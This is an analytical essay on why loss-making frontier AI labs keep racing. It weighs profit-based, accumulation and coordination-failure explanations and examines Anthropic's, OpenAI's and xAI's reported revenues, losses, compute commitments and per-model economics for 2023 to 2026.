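# Why loss-making AI labs keep racing: the unprofitability puzzle for explanations based on profit

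## Profit, capital accumulation and the puzzle of the loss-making labs

The AI race is the competition among a handful of companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These companies are called frontier labs because their models are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent firms. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and Meta runs its AI work in-house. A lab is racing, and not just competing, when it spends more and releases faster than it would if its rivals held back. A lab's largest cost is compute, the processing capacity it needs to train and run its models.

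A common explanation of the race is that the labs are in it for the money. On its face this is odd, because several of the companies at the front have lost billions of dollars a year and have raised their spending anyway. The difficulty comes down to three claims:

1. Profit drives the race.
2. The labs make no profit.
3. The labs go on racing.

Any two of these claims are easy to believe together, but all three are not: companies do what is profitable, building frontier models is unprofitable, and companies keep building them. If the first two are true, companies should stop building frontier models.

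The second claim needs some care, since Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising and can carry AI as one cost among many. The puzzle is sharpest for labs with no other business to lean on. The economics writer Grace Blakeley, in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, picks out OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies whose fate hangs entirely on their language models. Neither, she writes, has yet made a profit, and both want to list on the stock market at valuations of $1 trillion. (A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by what buyers pay for some of its shares.)

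### Capitalism or coordination failure

Most people who look beyond the labs' executives for a deeper cause of the race blame either capitalism or a coordination failure. In a coordination failure, each participant acts sensibly given what the others are doing, but the outcome is one nobody wanted.

Supporters of the two views argued over a cover story in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) argued that AI companies cut corners on safety to win market share, and that "profit-maximizing actors will continue barreling forward" while the public bears the risk. His best example is Google. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of staff, some of whom called Bard "a pathological liar". He also points out that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began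 as independent organisations with a mission. By the time he wrote, DeepMind was a Google subsidiary, Microsoft had acquired 49 percent of OpenAI's for-profit arm for $13 billion, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. Lovely ends by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity".

Yet the people in the article give different accounts of why anyone builds these systems. Lovely allows that some may want only the glory of creating a superintelligence. A developer at a leading lab told him that the heads of the labs truly believe AI will make money unnecessary, so profit-seeking is "largely instrumental", a way to raise funds, after which the investors start pressing for profit. Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubting that anyone's intentions matter much under such competitive pressure. Although the article argues against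 capitalism, Hendrycks's remark expresses the coordination view, which isn't about profit.

When Lovely posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, the replies criticized its last line. One commenter accepted that capitalist competition speeds AI up and makes safety harder, but denied that capitalism is special in this respect. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, spent a larger share of its GDP on research in 1980 than the United States did, and caused the Chernobyl disaster. In China the state sets many of the priorities for AI, and the commenter saw no reason why it would want AI less without markets.

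Another reply made a narrower case for the link to capitalism. It argued that AI progress comes mainly from accumulating computing hardware, and that capitalist institutions let people own hardware and collect income from it. A central planner could in theory spend 20% of GDP on chips, but the officials deciding this would have only a weak incentive to do so, because they would not personally receive the returns. The person making this argument mostly counted it in capitalism's favour. The response was that capitalism probably does speed AI up, but not by enough to make the economic system a useful frame for thinking about existential risk.

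Lovely conceded a good deal. The philosopher David Chalmers had already told him that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. But Lovely said he was describing the world as it is, and he found it interesting that the leading labs are all corporations. A firm that can cut its labour costs has much less to weigh than a government, which has to balance growth and military advantage against stability and popular support.

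The Soviet example shows that states without capitalists can race, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks abolishing capitalism would end the danger. But it doesn't show what drives the current race, because different races can have different causes.

Writers who prefer the coordination view often call the problem "Moloch", after a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander collects cases in which competitors ruin something they all value. A factory owner would like to pay his garment workers more, but rivals would undercut him. Countries would rather not buy missiles, but a country without them risks invasion. In each case somebody finds a way to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value, and the rest must do the same or drop out. Alexander considers capitalism a big part of Moloch, but not all of it.

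His most useful example for the puzzle is the dollar auction. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay and gets nothing. Once two people have bid close to a dollar, each loses less by bidding a little more than by dropping out, provided the other then gives up. So the bids can run far past a dollar, and both bidders lose money. Someone who blames Moloch can therefore easily accept that the labs lose money and keep racing, since this kind of trap produces heavy losses.

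The coordination account explains why no lab stops racing, but not what the labs are racing for. If they are racing for profit, somebody still has to explain why they expect there to be any. If they are racing for power, glory or the survival of the firm, then the claim that profit drives the race is in doubt for a different reason. The two explanations therefore compete less than the forum exchange suggests, since one concerns what the labs want and the other why they can't stop.

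More recently, Schneier and Sanders (2026) defend the capitalist explanation in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. They argue that market incentives, not the technology, lead labs to retrain models constantly at the largest possible scale. They contrast American labs with Chinese developers, who give away smaller and cheaper models, and with Switzerland, where public institutions built a model called Apertus as a public good. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of market incentives. By their own account, the US government is trying to keep the best chips from China, and the Chinese government is encouraging its firms to build models that older chips can train, so Chinese developers may be frugal out of necessity. Apertus shows that people can build a model without racing, but few would have disputed that.

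Critics of capitalism also disagree about whether profit speeds up AI. D.L. Jacobs, writing in Compact after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, argued that the profit motive holds AI back, because companies put it behind paywalls and use its potential only where doing so is profitable. He sees the race as a contest over who controls the technology and collects the benefits. He and Lovely could both be right, since a company can rush to build a system and then ration access to it. But profit clearly plays different roles in different people's arguments.

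### Three meanings of "profit drives the race"

There are at least three things someone might mean by it.

The simplest explanation based on profit is that labs race because racing already earns them a realised profit, meaning revenue minus costs over a period that has ended. Few writers defend this explicitly. Lovely comes closest when he writes of a machine that is printing gold faster than ever, but his evidence is that Microsoft's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in the year after ChatGPT came out. That was a gain for Microsoft's shareholders, not money that OpenAI had earned. He also described OpenAI as getting closer to profitability, but it went on to lose billions.

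Someone might instead mean that labs race because they expect to profit later. The motive is then expected profit, the profit that managers or investors anticipate, weighted by how likely they think it is. Blakeley holds this view. She argues that very large corporations can ignore short-run profit and pursue long-run wealth and power. Her example is Amazon, which lost money for years while investors bet, correctly, that Jeff Bezos could build a monopoly. She thinks today's investors are making the same bet and that it will mostly fail. These claims are consistent, because expected profit can explain what investors do even if the profit never comes.

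The third meaning is mainly about the people and institutions who own capital. On this reading, labs race because those owners have to keep making their capital grow, whatever any one firm earns. This process, in which owners invest money to get more money and then invest that too, is called capital accumulation. Blakeley also leans this way when she notes that companies such as the chip designer Nvidia fund OpenAI while it loses money because their own profits depend on its success.

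### Marx's formula

The accumulation reading goes back to Karl Marx, who in *Capital Volume One* begins with ordinary buying and selling and asks how money turns into capital. A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread ends up with something to eat, and the sequence is over. A merchant who spends $100 on cloth to sell it for $110 starts and finishes with money, so the only point of the exercise is the extra $10. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, in which money buys commodities that then sell for more money. A University of Texas study guide to Chapter 4 defines M′ as M + ΔM, where ΔM is the gain, and quotes Marx's remark that the process "would be absurd and empty" if it only exchanged two equal sums.

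The merchant's errand, unlike the weaver's, has no natural end. The merchant ends up with money again, and the reason for spending the $100 applies equally to the $110. Chips or houses would suit the merchant as well as cloth if they sold for more than they cost.

*Capital Volume II* expands the middle of the formula, giving M–C … P … C′–M′. The capitalist buys materials and labour, runs production (P), and sells a product worth more than what went into it. For a frontier lab, the purchases are compute, electricity and researchers' work. Production is training and running the model, and the sale is a subscription or access fee. A loss appears at the final step if sales bring in less than the lab spent. But a lab sells access to its last model while buying chips for the next, so a year's accounts combine parts of different circuits. The lab can therefore book a loss in a year when no circuit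 has failed.

It also matters whose money is going round. When a lab buys chips, the chip designer has made its sale, whether or not the lab ever gets its own money back. An investor who buys shares in a lab and later sells them at a higher price has gone from M to M′ even if the lab has never earned a cent. (Marx called such tradable claims on future income fictitious capital.)

The formula explains why owners of capital look for something that grows, but not why they choose AI. Blakeley points out that the roughly $1 trillion big technology companies have put into the boom could have gone into renewables, drugs or housing. An explanation based on accumulation therefore needs a further reason for the choice of AI.

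### What the losses contradict

On the pays-now reading, a lab races only while racing brings it a realised profit. This lab is racing without one, so anyone who holds that reading must either revise it or deny that the lab is racing without a realised profit.

Suppose a lab races because it expects to profit later. In an invented example, its backers expect to lose $10 billion a year for five years and see a one-in-ten chance of ending up with a business worth $1 trillion. Ignoring the time value of money, they are spending $50 billion for an expected $100 billion. Given those beliefs, racing makes sense even though the lab loses money in all five years. If the losses are larger or last longer than planned, the backers have some reason to lower their estimate of success, which gradually weakens the explanation based on later profit but doesn't contradict it.

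The accumulation reading depends even less on the labs' own accounts. It concerns the returns that owners of capital get across all their holdings, and a lab's loss can be a supplier's revenue. So the argument that profit can't be driving the labs because they lose money works against only one of the three readings. The other two avoid this objection, but it isn't obvious what evidence would count against them.

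Writers on the race have offered five main answers to the puzzle:

1. The losses are investments, because the labs are paying now for models, customers and capacity that they expect to bring in profit later.
2. Rising valuations reward the race without any profit, since founders, staff and investors can make capital gains when the price of their shares goes up.
3. Surplus capital needs an outlet, because its owners hold more than they can invest at the usual rate of profit (Marxists call this overaccumulation) and AI can absorb a great deal of it.
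4. The firms are buying a strategic position, which they want to hold before a rival does, even if it earns them nothing for now.
5. The people who run and fund the labs believe that AI will transform the economy and society, and they would spend heavily to build it even if they doubted that they would make money.

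## What the labs earn and lose

The puzzle's second claim, that the labs make no profit, is true of some frontier labs and only partly true of others. One reason is that "profit" can refer to several figures in the same accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating profit of almost $1 billion and a net loss of $66 billion.

An operating profit or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The net result also counts everything else, including interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owes. Cash burn is the cash a company uses up beyond what its business brings in. A lab can do well on one measure and terribly on another, and headlines about the labs' losses don't always specify the measure.

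The evidence is also much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. An S-1 has to include audited annual accounts, and Financial Express (2026) lists the main lines of Anthropic's. Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amended version on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the 2026 figures in that version are unaudited.

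OpenAI hasn't published its accounts. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) gives figures for 2024 and 2025 from audited documents he obtained, which he says the Financial Times independently verified. For 2026 there are only press reports. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) covers a presentation OpenAI gave to investors in November, and CNA (2026) reports projections from The Information, a technology news site.

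| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Net result | Cash flow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024 | 3.7 | −8.8 | −8.8 | – | Leaked, audited |
| OpenAI 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | −60.4 | – | Leaked, audited |
| OpenAI Q2 2026 | 6.7* | −10.1 | – | – | Press reports |
| OpenAI Q3 2026 | 10.0 | −10.9 | – | – | Press reports |
| OpenAI 2026, projected | 35* | – | – | −45 | Press reports |
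| OpenAI 2027, projected | 105 | – | – | −40 | Press reports |
| Anthropic 2023 | 0.04 | −0.6 | −1.5 | – | Filed, audited |
| Anthropic 2024 | 0.4 | −3.0 | −8.3 | – | Filed, audited |
| Anthropic 2025 | 4.6 | −8.1 | −42.0 | – | Filed, audited |
| Anthropic Q1 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7* | −14.4* | – | Filed, unaudited |
| Anthropic Q2 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 | −66.3 | – | Filed, unaudited |
| Anthropic first half of 2026 | 16.3 | −0.7 | −80.7 | +3.9 | Filed, unaudited |
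| Anthropic Q3 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −23.3 | +2.7* | Filed, unaudited |

All figures are in billions of dollars. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others, and a dash marks one missing from these reports. The cash column shows projected burn for OpenAI and cash flow from operations for Anthropic.

In 2025, OpenAI's operating loss was 160% of its revenue and Anthropic's was 176%, including a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies then grew quickly, but by the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic was losing about three cents.

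### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

According to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 is one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. The loss is a poor measure of how the business did.

Revenue was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the previous year's. Running the company cost roughly $17.0 billion, including $8.9 billion for compute and infrastructure, which left an operating loss of $693 million. Most of the net loss came from a $72.4 billion charge outside operations, and other non-operating items account for the remaining $7.7 billion or so.

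The big charge comes from the way Anthropic raised money. Backers such as Amazon and Google gave it billions of dollars through convertible notes, a kind of debt that later turns into shares. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, explain that the notes gained value as Anthropic's valuation rose sharply. Because the notes count as debt, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

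Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that will turn into a tenth of its shares. While the company is worth $10 billion, the note is worth $1 billion. If investors later value the company at $50 billion, the note is worth $5 billion, and the company books a $4 billion loss. No money has left the company, and its sales and costs haven't changed.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the $80.7 billion is a real expense in some senses but not in others. The other shareholders do bear a cost, because they gave away a stake that turned out to be very valuable. But this isn't a cost of building or running Claude, and it stops once the notes have become shares. It also grows with investors' optimism, so the figure mostly reflects a rise in Anthropic's price and is weak evidence that racing is ruinous.

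Net and operating results can move in opposite directions. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that the net loss fell from $66.3 billion in the second quarter to $23.3 billion in the third. The operating result got worse over the same period.

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the half-year, or 10% of revenue, compared with a loss of $693 million before adjustments. The adjusted figure excludes about $2.3 billion of share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. It still includes compute costs, such as those for training models.

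The adjusted figure is a fair guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills, since neither cost uses up cash. It is a worse guide to whether Anthropic covers its costs, because employees would presumably want higher salaries if they got no shares, and the shares they do get dilute other shareholders' stakes. On the ordinary operating measure, Anthropic made a small loss.

The cash figures are more favourable. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, subtracts capital spending of $482 million and gets about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. Share-based pay and donation charges explain about half of the gap between this cash inflow and the operating loss. Anthropic also earned more than $1 billion in interest on its reserves.

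thezvi concludes from this that Anthropic is profitable. He points out that it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. By that count it has used only about $10 billion since 2021, much less than its reported net loss for 2025 alone. He is right about cash, but "profitable" is too strong for a half-year with an operating loss.

### From profit back to loss

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Blakeley's remark that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made a profit therefore holds for net results, but not for Anthropic's operating result in that quarter.

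The profit lasted one quarter. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by 47%, to $17.0 billion, but operating costs rose faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, leaving a loss of $567 million. Rijo quotes Anthropic's two main reasons from the amended filing. The company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts, and it took $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

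Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so we can learn little about the business from that part of the loss. The expensive compute is harder to dismiss, because a fast-growing lab could easily run short of capacity again. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and customers wanted more than it had booked, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

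Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had been 144% in the second quarter, and that price cuts and contract discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic tells investors it expects that "our losses will continue". Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thinks the company could return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses.

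### The $895 billion in commitments

The bigger doubt about Anthropic concerns its future costs. By the time of the amended filing, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Very little of this sum appears in its losses so far, because a commitment is a promise to pay later.

According to The Standard, about $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $67.8 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, the next year's commitments would exceed it, even before salaries.

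The largest contracts are with Broadcom (about $161 billion of equipment leases), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside the stated total. Hindustan Times identifies these as planned spending on chips from Google and AMD.

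Anthropic can get out of some of these contracts, though. Muppidi and Hirsch mention that it can end its SpaceX lease, which runs to 2029, from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But Tully found that 70% of the value of seven contracts in the original filing, worth $630 billion in total, was non-cancellable. Anthropic therefore owes $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, more than three times the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised another $107.3 billion, including a private placement.

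*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. It will get there easily if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but if demand for products such as its coding tool is close to saturation, it could struggle to pay for capacity that it can't cancel.

### OpenAI's losses

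OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are easier to summarise, because it lost a great deal on nearly every measure. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion:

- $19.18 billion on research and development
- $7.5 billion on cost of revenue, which probably consists largely of the cost of running models for users
- $5.73 billion on sales and marketing
- $1.57 billion on administration

OpenAI spent more on research than it earned in revenue. It would have lost money even without doing any research, because its other three costs together exceeded revenue by about $1.7 billion. It paid $17.2 billion to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute that year and a large shareholder, which was also more than its revenue.

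OpenAI's operating loss was $20.92 billion, and its net loss was $60.35 billion. As at Anthropic, most of the difference comes from a change in the value of claims that convert into shares, here $41.55 billion. Zitron connects this charge with OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company that year. His headline figure of $38.5 billion is the part of the net loss that belongs to OpenAI's own shareholders, excluding the part that belongs to other investors in the group.

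Another published figure for OpenAI's 2025 loss, about $8 billion, is too low if the operating loss was $20.92 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives this figure as the loss without the accounting adjustment and claims that it better reflects the underlying business, but the operating loss never included that adjustment.

PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third, on third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion. OpenAI lost about as much in those two quarters as in all of 2025.

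OpenAI's actual losses may be somewhat larger. PYMNTS also reports that OpenAI's *adjusted* operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. A loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion is a margin of exactly −109%, so the reported losses are probably adjusted ones. If OpenAI leaves out share pay as Anthropic does, its ordinary operating loss was higher. The adjusted margin improved because revenue grew by a larger percentage than costs, but the loss in dollars still rose.

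Projections suggest that the losses will continue. According to CNA, OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, although it expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. At the end of 2025 it had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. The cash it plans to burn in 2026 is nearly twice what it had at the start of the year, so it needs new money from investors or lenders.

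### The dispute over OpenAI's revenue

Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflicted in the autumn of 2026. In late September, several outlets put its annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion. Annualised revenue is the sales of a short period, often one month, projected over a full year. In early October, the Financial Times reported that the figure at the end of September was close to $50 billion, citing documents OpenAI had given its investors.

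The gap came from how the labs count sales through partners, not from a collapse in OpenAI's sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow the accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

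The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies. Reports differ on how it was calculated. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports that investors calculated it themselves by adding 70% growth to an estimate of $40 billion for August. That gives $68 billion, the figure CNBC had reported. But Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told CNBC the $68 billion counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships.

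The lower figure fits the later quarterly results. If OpenAI's revenue grew 50% from the second quarter to reach $10 billion in the third, steady monthly growth would put September's revenue at about $3.8 billion, or $45 billion a year.

The accounting dispute does not affect how much either lab loses. If a cloud provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic records revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while OpenAI records revenue of $80, and both have $80 left. The dispute does affect comparisons of the labs' sales, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. Anthropic's sales look larger relative to OpenAI's than they would if both labs used the same method.

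This also means that the ratio of loss to revenue makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should. But raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 40%, the proportional increase from $50 billion to $70 billion, still leaves an operating loss of almost 80% of revenue.

### Labs with other income

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX. SpaceX reports its AI business as a separate segment, now under the name Super Intelligence, which also includes the social network X and a fast-growing data-centre operation. The segment's revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

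Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* (2026) reports a profit of $431 million for the AI business, after a loss of $1.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025. It calls this net income, but the number looks like an operating profit. The segment's revenue rose by about $6.7 billion and its costs by $4.6 billion, and the difference of about $2.1 billion almost exactly accounts for the change from loss to profit.

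SpaceX's AI revenue is weak evidence that building frontier models is profitable. CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that most of this revenue came from renting out computing capacity. The tenants include Anthropic and Google, so SpaceX is earning money from its rivals' spending, and its own model, Grok, may still be losing money.

The segment also spent $16.4 billion on capital investment in the quarter, more than twice its revenue. A company that buys chips and buildings spreads their cost over several years of accounts, whereas a lab that rents compute generally records the cost as it uses the capacity. So SpaceX's AI business can report an operating profit while using a lot of cash.

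Advertising makes Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta profitable overall, though their frontier models may still lose money. Alphabet also earns money from Anthropic by selling it computing capacity. It owns shares in Anthropic too, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic.

### Where the puzzle holds

The puzzle is strongest for OpenAI. It has lost money on its operations every year from 2024 on, the loss has grown with its revenue, and it plans to burn tens of billions of dollars more in 2027. All of this holds without the accounting charges that increase its net loss, and whichever revenue figure one accepts.

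Anthropic also fit the puzzle until the end of 2025. In 2026 it has come close to breaking even and its operations have brought in cash, so a critic can't simply say that it races at a heavy loss. The puzzle now is why a company with a $17 billion quarter has promised to spend $895 billion. Anthropic's earlier record still counts against the pays-now reading, because it raced through three years of operating losses before it had a profitable quarter.

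The puzzle probably applies to xAI's model-building, but SpaceX's combined figures don't show how much Grok costs. Alphabet and Meta are profitable, so their survival is not a puzzle, though one can still ask why they spend their profits on AI. A loss-making lab raises the further question of why others keep paying for it.

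## The view that losses are investments in later profit

The simplest answer is that a lab's backers cover its losses because they expect to get more money back later. If so, the losses are compatible with a profit motive. A company that builds a factory for profit also spends money before the factory earns any.

Accounting makes a lab look worse than a manufacturer building a factory. The manufacturer spreads the cost of the factory over the years it uses it, so it can report a profit during construction. A lab generally counts the cost of training a model immediately, before the model has earned anything. So a lab that makes a series of good investments, each larger than the last, can report growing losses. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument.

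### Each model as a separate business

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument in August 2025 on the Cheeky Pint podcast, in the episode *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. He suggested that each model is like a business with its own profit and loss. In his example, quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a lab spends $100 million in 2023 to train a model that brings in $200 million in 2024. But in 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion training a successor.

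Suppose the pattern continues, with each model costing ten times as much as the last and bringing in twice its cost the following year, except that from 2026 the lab stops raising its training budget.

| Year | Income from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 2026 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
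| 2027 | 20 | 10 | +10 |

Every model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $8 billion in two years. In 2026 it trains another $10 billion model instead of a $100 billion one and makes a profit of $10 billion. If it had trained the $100 billion model, it would have lost $80 billion that year.

The round numbers in Amodei's example have some basis in his earlier forecasts. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he said the most expensive models at the time cost about $100 million each. He expected $1 billion models the next year and models costing several billion dollars, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025. Anthropic's actual operating loss in 2025 was $8.1 billion, almost the same as in the example. The similarity is partly luck, since Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion rather than the example's $2 billion.

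A lab can make a profit while its training budget is still growing. Suppose each dollar of training brings in *r* dollars the next year, and the budget grows by a factor of *g* every year. If last year's budget was *C*, the lab takes in *rC* this year and spends *gC*, so its profit or loss is (*r* − *g*)*C*. A model pays for itself if *r* is more than 1, but the lab makes a profit only if *r* is more than *g*. In Amodei's example, *r* is 2 and *g* is 10. The lab would break even if its budget doubled each year instead.

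For this to work, *r* has to count only the money left after paying for inference (running the trained model to answer customers' requests). If the lab spends 50 cents on inference for every dollar of sales, $200 million of sales leaves $100 million, and a model that cost $100 million only breaks even.

### A lab whose models earn back 90 percent

Now change one number. Each model brings in 90% of its cost instead of 200%, and everything else stays the same.

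The company loses $100 million in 2023, $910 million in 2024 and $9.1 billion in 2025. These losses are only slightly worse than those of the lab whose models double their money. But once the training budget levels off, the good lab makes $10 billion a year, while the bad one loses $1 billion a year for as long as it continues. If both labs had stopped training after 2025 and only sold their existing models, the good one would have taken in $22.2 billion on the $11.1 billion it spent, and the bad one just under $10 billion on the same spending.

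We should expect big, growing losses whether or not Amodei is right, so we can't judge his claim by their size. We need to know what particular models cost and how much revenue they brought in.

### What GPT-5 earned back

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated whether OpenAI's GPT-5 earned back its development cost.

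OpenAI doesn't publish figures for single models, so they looked at everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. They worked out revenue from two reported figures. OpenAI had its first month with more than $1 billion of revenue in July, and it ended the year at about $1.7 billion a month. That gives about $6 billion for the four months. Against this they set four costs of running the business:

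- $4 billion for inference, including inference for people who use ChatGPT free
- $1 billion for staff who work on running the products and not on research
- $0.5 billion for sales and marketing
- $0.2 billion for legal, office and administrative costs

Revenue minus inference costs leaves about $2 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%, compared with the usual 60% to 80% for software companies. After the other three costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, and it probably made a loss after paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under their agreement. These figures exclude research costs.

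The researchers then estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development between releasing its earlier model o3 in April and launching GPT-5 in August. OpenAI therefore recovered about 40% of that spending while GPT-5 was its flagship model, well below the 90% recovered by the bad lab above.

The weak point of this estimate is which research it counts. Work on older models such as o1 probably helped GPT-5, and including it would raise GPT-5's cost. Some of the spending between April and August will help later models, and excluding that share would lower the cost. Sevilla and colleagues admit there is no clean way to divide the money between models, though they think their four-month window is conservative.

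The audited accounts that Zitron obtained show higher research spending in 2025 than Sevilla and colleagues assumed ($19.2 billion instead of $15 billion), but also a better gross margin, about 43%. With these figures, the same calculation gives a gross profit of $2.6 billion and a development cost of $6.7 billion, so GPT-5 still recovers just under 40% of its development cost.

A longer lifetime helps more. In a footnote, Sevilla and colleagues extend the period to early 2026 by counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same family. Gross profit then reaches about $4 billion, but adding at least two months of research for GPT-5.2 raises the cost above $7 billion. By then the family had recovered roughly 55% of that cost and was still on sale. They suggest it might break even after three more months if the true cost was close to their minimum.

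So Amodei's account was probably false for GPT-5, at least during the months when it was OpenAI's leading model. But GPT-5 is only one model, and Amodei runs a different lab.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's margins

Anthropic's operating margin improved from about −180% in the first half of 2025 to −4% a year later, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. In the first half of 2025, its operating loss was $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion.

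The margin improved because revenue grew 14-fold, faster than spending. This seems to support Amodei's account, but in his example the lab becomes profitable because its training budget levels off, and Anthropic's spending kept rising. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company's research spending rose about fivefold over that year, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of its compute spending at fourfold a year. In the terms used above, *g* stayed high and *r* nearly caught up with it.

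Much of the change came from inference. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85 cents a year later. That increase cuts the sales a model needs to pay for itself from more than eight times its training cost to less than 1.2 times.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between serving customers and research. If it counts some serving costs as research, the 85-cent figure is too high. Revenue per dollar of *all* compute doesn't depend on this division, and it rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so the improvement is real. But Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, reports that it fell back to $1.72 in the third quarter. The $2.08 figure may also be unusually high, because customers wanted more capacity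 than Anthropic had, which left few chips idle. Anthropic warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

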